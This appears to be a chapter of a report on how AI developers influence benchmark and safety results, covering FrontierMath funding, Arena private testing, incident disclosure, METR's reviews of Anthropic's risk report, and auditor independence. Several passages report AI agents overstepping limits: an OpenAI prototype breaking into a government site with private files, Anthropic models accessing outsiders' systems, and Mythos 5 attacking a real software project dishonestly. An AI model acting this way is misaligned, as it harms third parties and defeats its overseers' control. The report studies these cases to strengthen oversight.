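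### Who pays for the benchmark

A developer can influence results before anyone runs a test, for example by funding the benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, leading models could solve less than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just above 25%. Fortune (2025) reports that the public learned only that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

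Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. A contractor's complaint on the forum LessWrong drew wider attention to the matter in January 2025, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not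 stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for that omission.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It can learn which topics the test covers, pick the version of a model that does best on it, and adjust the software around the model. Outsiders can't check whether the developer did any of this or kept a verbal promise.

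Withholding the solutions to 50 problems offered some protection against misuse, because OpenAI would have to solve problems that can take a specialist days. But the economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions, and that Epoch's messages about the set had been muddled. Those messages did conflict. In January, Besiroglu referred to a set "unseen-by-OpenAI", whereas Epoch's fuller account said that it was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would get the questions. Fifty problems are also too few to expose anything but a large exaggeration. If a model solves 13 of them, or 26%, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 40%.

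Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI's earlier figure came from a prerelease version, and the set of problems had changed, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. For almost four months, though, outsiders had only the figure that OpenAI, the benchmark's sponsor, had reported for its own model.

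Epoch has since made the relationship much easier to see. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch also corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Most outsiders could not have found these errors because nearly all the problems are private. Epoch can also use errors in the official answers to look for leaks, since a model that reproduced an unusual wrong answer had probably seen it.

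A newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), avoids leaked solutions by using 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, so a developer can't improve its official score by spending more or retrying. The protection against leaks weakens as the problems are solved. Seventeen now have solutions, and Epoch AI (2026) has had to confirm that the models' training data came from before those solutions. Safety testers can't easily use unsolved questions, but they could copy the fixed budget and the single attempt.

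### When the evaluator sells training data

OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from Epoch, so Epoch has been selling work to a company whose models it ranks. The conflict of interest is greater when the evaluator sells training data.

Suppose a firm pays doctors to write practice questions and sells them to Halden, the imaginary developer. The same doctors write the secret questions for the firm's medical leaderboard. Halden's model learns their style, their favourite topics and their idea of a good answer. It then outranks the model of a rival that bought data elsewhere, although nobody leaked a question and the two models would serve a hospital equally well. Halden's high rank makes the firm's data more attractive, and the rival now has a reason to buy some. If the firm's largest customer does badly, the firm must also decide whether to publish the result.

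Keeping the questions secret normally protects a benchmark, but here it also prevents outsiders from comparing the test with the training data. Outsiders can still ask whether the firm names its customers and whether different people write the test questions and the training questions. They can also check whether the customers' models still lead on another organization's test.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can gain from training on data that resembles a test. They trained three copies of a small model, each with a different share of data from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with one of Meta's small models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena's users, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

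| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on extra Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but slightly lowered its general knowledge score. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and now calls itself Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain does not apply to Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, because although ArenaHard normally ranks models almost exactly as Arena's voters do, it may not do so for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is better evidence that training on data similar to a test can raise a model's score without making it more useful elsewhere.

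### Choosing among 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about private testing on Arena, where developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how they did, and decide which to release. Arena rates AI models from visitors' blind votes using a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

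Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private entries, they collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta shortly before Llama 4's release, 10 to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to universities. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images.

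These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its developer. Meta's lead partly reflects timing, since the researchers happened to collect data just before a major Meta release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with an abstract that no longer named Meta.

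When a developer tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. If all the variants are equally good, only chance separates their scores. The table shows how far the highest score would then be above the true level on average. The first points column uses a standard deviation of 11 points, which matches the error ranges in Singh and colleagues' own trial. The second uses 6.3, roughly what 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents would give.

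| Variants tested | Excess in standard deviations | Points, if one is 11 | Points, if one is 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

If 27 variants were equally good, luck would have raised the highest score among them by about two standard deviations, or 13 to 22 points. Voters prefer a model with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time, so the apparent difference in quality would be tiny. But many models have ratings so close that a few points can move one past several others.

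Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model that handles images. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error ranges overlap, so the scores do not show a real difference. Identical copies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Because of this chance variation, a developer gains by publishing only the higher score. The gap was wider between two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

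The two sides disagree far more about the total effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its results inconsistently. In one part of their text they give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 from testing 20. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's case, points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. The note also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

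LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, but the practice may still mislead readers. Suppose the 27 variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 11. The top scorer would be about 46 points above the average variant, with roughly 35 of those points reflecting voters' preferences and 11 due to luck. New votes would gradually remove the 11 points but not the 35, even if the variant won by being chattier or more flattering and is no better at a customer's work. A rival that entered only one model had no such chance to find out what voters like.

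### Unequal data and the rules since

Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of users' questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a Reka model. One month's questions help developers prepare for the next month's, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

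LMArena says that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the share of open models in its official statistics was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it took from the paper. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper's total is 38.6% when open-weight models are included, so the two sides nearly agree on the share.

Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its public code listed only 47 as retired. Users' questions change over time, and a retired model's rating reflects only those asked before it was retired. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and found that retiring one halfway through such a change altered the final order of all four.

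LMArena denies that private testing was secret or that it favoured large companies. It says any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger developers submitted more because they build more models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But the company promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that they could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy did not. Willison, who follows these leaderboards far more closely than most buyers do, was surprised by the scale of the testing.

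The rules have changed in stages. LMArena (2025) stated in September that developers could test several variants, and that a model tested before release would have a preliminary score until enough new votes came in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, let developers list a model shortly before its public release if they confirmed in writing that it was identical to the version being released. Arena removes the model if the two differ, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena now shows public models at roughly equal rates, with some adjustments, and keeps a public list of retired models.

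Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to cap the number of private variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score. The latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, do neither. Under them, a developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing and receive its results privately. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. An outsider can see that a score is preliminary and can audit the votes that Arena releases, but still can't see whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27. Arena launched an Alignment Index in October 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026), so these rules could soon affect judgements about safety as well as ability.

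### Timing and surveys

A developer can publish a result before anyone else has one. On launch day, reporters may have only the company's own figures and a preliminary Arena score. The independent test of o3 came out after most of the coverage, and by then newer OpenAI models were scoring higher. Readers whose decision isn't urgent can wait, since they can see a result's date and whether anyone has repeated it, but they can't tell whether the company timed its launch to get ahead of an unfavourable report.

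Companies can also influence a safety index through their responses to its survey. A company that answers can provide favourable evidence about its internal practices, which the Future of Life Institute can't verify. If a company doesn't answer, the reviewers have only public information about it. Outsiders can see which companies replied, but not why the others didn't. When xAI skipped the 2026 survey, it may have expected its answers to lower its grade, lost interest in the index, or had nobody free to fill in the form.

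### Deliberate shaping and ordinary choices

Most of the practices described here have an innocent explanation. Developers often end up with several good versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and Arena votes are a reasonable way to help choose between them. A security team may limit an evaluator's access only to prevent theft. OpenAI may have paid for FrontierMath because it needed a harder test and few others would fund one.

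A reader doesn't need to know the developer's motive to interpret a score. Luck raises the top score among 27 equally good variants by the same amount whether the staff wanted to impress the public or to release their best model. The reader should correct for the selection procedure, which doesn't require accusing anyone.

Motive matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the company, because a developer that deliberately shaped one result will probably do it again where nobody can check. A company can show good faith by announcing, before it runs any tests, how it will choose between versions, and by reporting afterwards how many attempts it made. Outsiders can also look at how it treats unwelcome results. If its staff investigate and rerun tests that go badly but accept those that go well, the published results will be too favourable, even if every rerun had a sound technical reason.

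Halden's hacking test could have gone wrong in this way without anyone planning it. If a tool had crashed nine times during a mathematics test, the low score would have disappointed the staff, and they would probably have repaired the tool and started again. A low score on the hacking test was good news, so they had less reason to rerun it. An outsider could detect this difference in treatment only by comparing the company's records of failed and repeated runs across both kinds of test, and system cards rarely include those records.

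## Do readers discount results a developer influenced, and does outside review restore trust?

Readers of Halden's system card can't tell which failed runs the staff repeated, but they can see that Halden tested its own model. If they give the 12% result less weight for that reason, Halden gains less from any flattering choices it made. A developer that tested its model properly would also lose credibility, unless it could bring in an outsider whom readers trusted more.

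### What people say about companies that test themselves

In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, companies benefited from having their AI audited, but participants valued internal audits less than external ones. Similarly, in Kahdan and colleagues' experiments in Germany, certification by the company itself had almost no effect.

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey that found a similar preference. When asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of US adults chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. These figures add up to 157%, which means many people chose more than one tester. Someone who wants independent tests may still want the company to run its own.

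In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults by the polling company Verasight, 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said the rules mainly benefit the companies, 9% said they mainly protect the public, and a third did not know enough to say.

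Far fewer people had an opinion about a real dispute. Just after the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. Politics may have influenced the answers, since Republicans, whose party was in power, favored the government by 38% to 9% (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

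The polls measure what people would like to happen, not how much less a reader believes a 12% figure reported by the developer than the same figure from the UK AI Security Institute. In the Swiss labelling study, most people wanted a label, but it raised their trust only modestly. The experiment with 3,002 people comes closer to measuring the discount, because participants responded to particular kinds of audit, but it drew their attention to who had done the auditing, which a newspaper reader may never learn.

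Measuring this discount directly would require showing people the same result and varying only its source. A US team has done this with doctors.

### How doctors read company-funded trials

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent short summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied whether the trial's rigour was high, medium or low. They also randomly varied whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or gave no funder.

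The doctors responded to both a trial's rigour and its funding. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one. Naming a company as the funder cut the odds by about half compared with naming the NIH, and by about a third compared with naming no funder.

The discount for company funding was about the same at every level of rigour, but rigour mattered more than funding. If the two effects multiply, the odds for a high-rigour company-funded trial would be about 1.6 times those for a medium-rigour NIH-funded trial.

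Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of the journal that published the study, objected in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data, whoever paid for it. That would be right if readers could see every way a sponsor can tilt a trial. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, reviewed earlier comparisons and found that company-funded studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others, even though they were no worse on most of the standard checks of method. Some discount therefore seems reasonable even when the methods look sound.

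The right size for the discount is much harder to work out. Suppose independent researchers test 200 drugs, half of which work. They get a favourable result for 80 of the 100 that work and 20 of the 100 that don't, so a favourable result means an 80% chance that the drug works. Companies then test 200 drugs and get 127 favourable results, which is 27% more. If all the extra ones come from drugs that don't work, a favourable company result means only a 63% chance. But companies might instead run equally accurate trials and choose better drugs to test. In that case, 145 of their 200 drugs would work, and a favourable result would mean a 91% chance.

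Both explanations produce the same 127 favourable results, but one justifies a discount and the other justifies extra confidence. The doctors' reaction was sensible on average, but the study doesn't show that it was the right size. They were also saying what they would do with imaginary drugs.

People who read AI evaluations are less able to judge quality than these doctors. A specialist can recognise a badly designed trial from a summary, but most readers of a system card can't tell a four-day hacking test from a thorough one, so they have to rely mostly on who ran it. If they discount all self-reported results equally, a developer that spends an extra month on testing earns no more trust from them.

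The doctors also preferred a trial with no named funder to one that named a company, so a company would have done better to leave its name off. Readers can't discount a result for an interest they don't know about, so it mattered that the public did not know who had funded FrontierMath until OpenAI announced its score.

### Does publishing bad news earn credibility?

When a developer reports its own failure, readers have reason to think less of its model but more of its honesty. They have less reason to credit its honesty if the failure would have come out anyway.

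Suppose 100 candid developers and 100 secretive ones each have a serious incident. The candid ones all publish, while the secretive ones publish only when somebody else is about to expose them. If 10 of the secretive developers face exposure, 110 developers publish in total, and each has a 91% chance of being candid. If 80 face exposure, that chance is only 56%.

Experiments with mock juries support the idea that admitting something is better than being caught. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, found that damaging evidence did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first, apparently because jurors then found that side more credible. A developer's choice is different because its silence might keep the information hidden for years, whereas those jurors were going to hear the evidence either way.

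OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune. In the most damaging case, in June, a prototype model broke into a section of an Australian government health statistics site that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff check once a day.

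The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In November it announced plans for laws requiring developers to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models, so it had clearly decided not to rely on voluntary admissions. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an official review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including one to consider reporting deadlines. Ministers were responding to the break-in as well as the delay, so the episode can't show how they would have treated a prompt admission.

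Anthropic's record is mixed. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some records, and that staff noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The missing records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

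An outsider can't repeat that search, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million records that looked suspicious. But a company that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to widen the search or describe its earlier mistake. The fourth incident is also slight evidence for outside review, because staff found the gap while preparing to show their records to someone else.

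Anthropic had less choice about disclosing another incident, because the UK AI Security Institute already knew about it. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test the institute was running. Anthropic could still choose how to describe the incident, and its analysis called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack again 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. A company trying to play down the incident would be unlikely to have volunteered those figures.

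Yet Anthropic had played down such behaviour in a letter to Congress, writing that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, covers the letter and a long reply to critics from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei agrees that the company could have handled the matter better, but asks readers to consider its other sacrifices for safety, such as holding Mythos back from general release for months and making its filters against biological weapons strict enough to annoy the biologists who pay for its products.

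The actions Amodei lists are better signals than a statement of principles, which any company can issue. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. A reader could accept everything on the list and still want someone else to check the next letter.

Some admissions bring neither credit nor blame because few people notice them. On 14 August, Anthropic published a long risk report, and most of the coverage led with its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which had risen from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious item was the disclosure in a later chapter that, for 11 months, filters meant to stop the models helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations.

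Specialists who read a developer's bad news often have mixed reactions. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz welcomes the incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but finds their contents alarming. A company can also publish a candid report even when the people who write its reports distrust it. Mowshowitz quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough.

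### What made auditors in Gujarat tell the truth

If readers don't trust a developer's own results, the developer can hire an outside reviewer, but that reviewer then depends on the developer for its fee and next contract. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution.

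In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They sent engineers to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

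Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one kind of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the readings auditors reported fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

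The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would take an average plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The state regulator now had accurate reports to act on, and plant owners could no longer count on a false one.

This is encouraging for AI in one way, because the researchers improved the reports by changing how the auditors got their work, without needing unusually honest auditors. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements, or what the repeat measurements would achieve without random assignment.

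Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's danger, because an engineer can return to a chimney and take a second reading. A second team that reran a random fifth of Halden's hacking tasks would probably find the crashed tool. But if the two teams differed over whether someone more skilled could have got the model to do better, no measurement could settle the disagreement. Random checks would therefore catch careless and dishonest testing more reliably than they would catch honest testing that was too shallow.

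In most places, AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the Gujarat regulator. A bad report may embarrass a developer, but the developer usually decides whether to do anything about it.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

Under present terms, an outside review can depend entirely on the developer's own account. In October 2026, METR reviewed for Anthropic the section of the company's August risk report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report and did not test the models for the review or examine the underlying records.

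Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe was low, based on claims such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the harm from known misalignment is low. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

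A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be true but would mislead most readers, who would probably take it as an endorsement of the safeguards. Agreement based on a model's limited ability also goes out of date quickly, because the next model may be able to do more.

METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is low, and that a review like this would conclude "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it isn't. METR's agreement that the risk is low should then raise the reader's estimate only to 60%.

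METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have had too good an opinion of the monitoring. METR could warn readers without revealing the examples, which is perhaps the most useful thing an outside reviewer can do for people who will never see the evidence.

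Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or block its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but kept every conclusion. METR published a critical review even though Anthropic could have blocked it, which is evidence in favour of both organisations. But readers cannot know how many reviews, by METR or anyone else, developers have blocked.

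A second review, on AI's contribution to Anthropic's own research, followed two weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more material than the first, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. It added that the models might already have passed the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

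Readers had to take more of this second review on trust. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could say whether it had and whether the missing material mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

The October review itself was fully public but rested on thin evidence. The evidence behind the November review was much stronger, though readers could see only part of it. An expert might prefer the October review because it is easier to dispute. For readers who can't assess the evidence anyway, the November review is probably better, provided they trust METR.

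METR's habit of stating what redactions hide helps readers who cannot check the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted material had been important to its conclusions, except where the text said so. A reader with no technical training can understand that statement and notice when a later report omits it.

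Trust in METR depends partly on the people involved. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative American site, points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. Such ties are common in this small field, and they are a fair reason to ask who chose the reviewer. But one would not expect "far from adequate" from a crony, and the article gives no example of METR softening a finding.

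Some informed readers have given Anthropic credit just for submitting to outside review. In 2025, Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report, with a review by METR. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* found the conclusion unsurprising but called the report "a big deal as a matter of precedent".

Ordinary voters seem to do something similar with election audits. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans and varied both how an imaginary audit worked and what it found. How the audit was conducted affected confidence much more than what it found, unless it found exceptionally large errors. People who can't recount the votes themselves can still judge who is counting them, and they could judge an AI audit the same way if reports plainly stated how it was set up. However, a well-run audit might then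 reassure them about a model that did badly.

### Grading the audit

Assigning an audit a level is one way to state its arrangements plainly. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the risks of the company as a whole. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

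Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They say the two highest levels are not yet possible and call for research to make them possible. So for now, even a reputable auditor cannot rule out serious deception by a leading developer.

An assurance level would have helped people who heard about METR's reviews. The October review was based on a single document written by the company and gives less assurance than the November one, but a news report might describe both as "independent review finds risk low". However, people might mistake the level for a safety rating. If a developer failed an AAL-2 audit, a press release that mentioned only the level would still sound like good news. It would be safer to print the level with the verdict and a date, since under the proposal findings should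 lapse when the conditions behind them change.

A high level of assurance means little if the auditor is afraid of the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditing firm, and would have the auditors, rather than the company, decide what to measure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in a standard called AEF-1.

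A reader could check several of these conditions without understanding the tests, such as whether the evaluator sells anything else to the developer and whether the developer could have blocked publication. The developer could have blocked publication of METR's October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say they expect different terms in future. Anthropic had promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, but METR had already agreed to the October review by then.

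None of the disclosure rules changes who pays the auditors, which was central to the Gujarat reform. Brundage and colleagues say only that the field should urgently explore other ways of paying for audits. Several of them work for organisations that would get more business if audits became standard, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Their case for audits doesn't depend on that interest, but a more detached author might have pressed harder on payment.

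### A standards body run by the companies

Three of the largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have started to design their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

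The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies modeled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while SAFA would answer to nobody in government. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. They have not said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

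The argument for letting companies run such a body is that they know where the problems are. An engineer who has spent months running hacking tests knows that tools crash and would think to require developers to report crashes, which an official might never ask about. The companies also have the newest models, the money to hire specialists, and the ability to change a standard in weeks. Industry insiders say that the government's testers at CAISI lack the expertise and funding to examine the most complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). CAISI's small budget lends some support to their claim.

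Those insiders may also prefer to be tested by colleagues. The same companies would write the standard, decide which models it covers, and certify the people who check whether they have met it. An auditor that embarrassed one of the founding companies would have to renew its certificate with the organisation those companies founded. The old Gujarat auditors were in a similar position, except that they depended directly on their clients rather than on an organisation of clients.

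SAFA's influence could spread beyond its members. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If SAFA's certificate became the usual proof of an auditor's competence, the companies would have a say in who could do those audits.

Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, says some people in the industry fear that the AI safety organization Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up would create a new barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little part in writing the standards. Meta would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products, which would leave readers with the self-reported results they already discount.

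The list of possible leaders shows how hard it is to find people who are both expert and independent. Li reports that the working group has considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder and one of the three people who wrote its October review, as a scientific adviser. She may not have been approached, and some names on the list may no longer be under consideration. Her expertise clearly qualifies her, but if she advised a body that certified evaluators, METR could hardly apply for certification without raising the kind of doubts about independence that certification is supposed to settle.

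The public would probably prefer a different arrangement. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults which of six kinds of institution they would trust most to manage powerful AI. Respondents favoured partnerships between several countries and partnerships between government and business over a private company or the US government alone. This is another stated preference. A SAFA would start at a disadvantage, though a well-known chairman and a few prompt, harsh verdicts might win people round.

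Dividing up the work of an audit can let companies contribute their expertise without controlling the outcome. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In the nine auditing systems they studied, all in high-risk American industries, government bodies took a larger part where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and outsiders could get hurt. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

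AI resembles aviation on most of these measures, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to a model's workings. Private firms could review governance and security under public supervision. The paper describes how industries arrange their audits but does not measure which arrangements work best. The recommendation would also be expensive to follow, since a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

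Brundage and colleagues suggest a cheaper, private check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. SAFA could do much of this if the three companies gave up the final say on SAFA's standards. The companies could also copy the Gujarat rules without waiting for a law, by paying evaluators' fees into a common fund and letting someone outside the companies assign evaluators at random.
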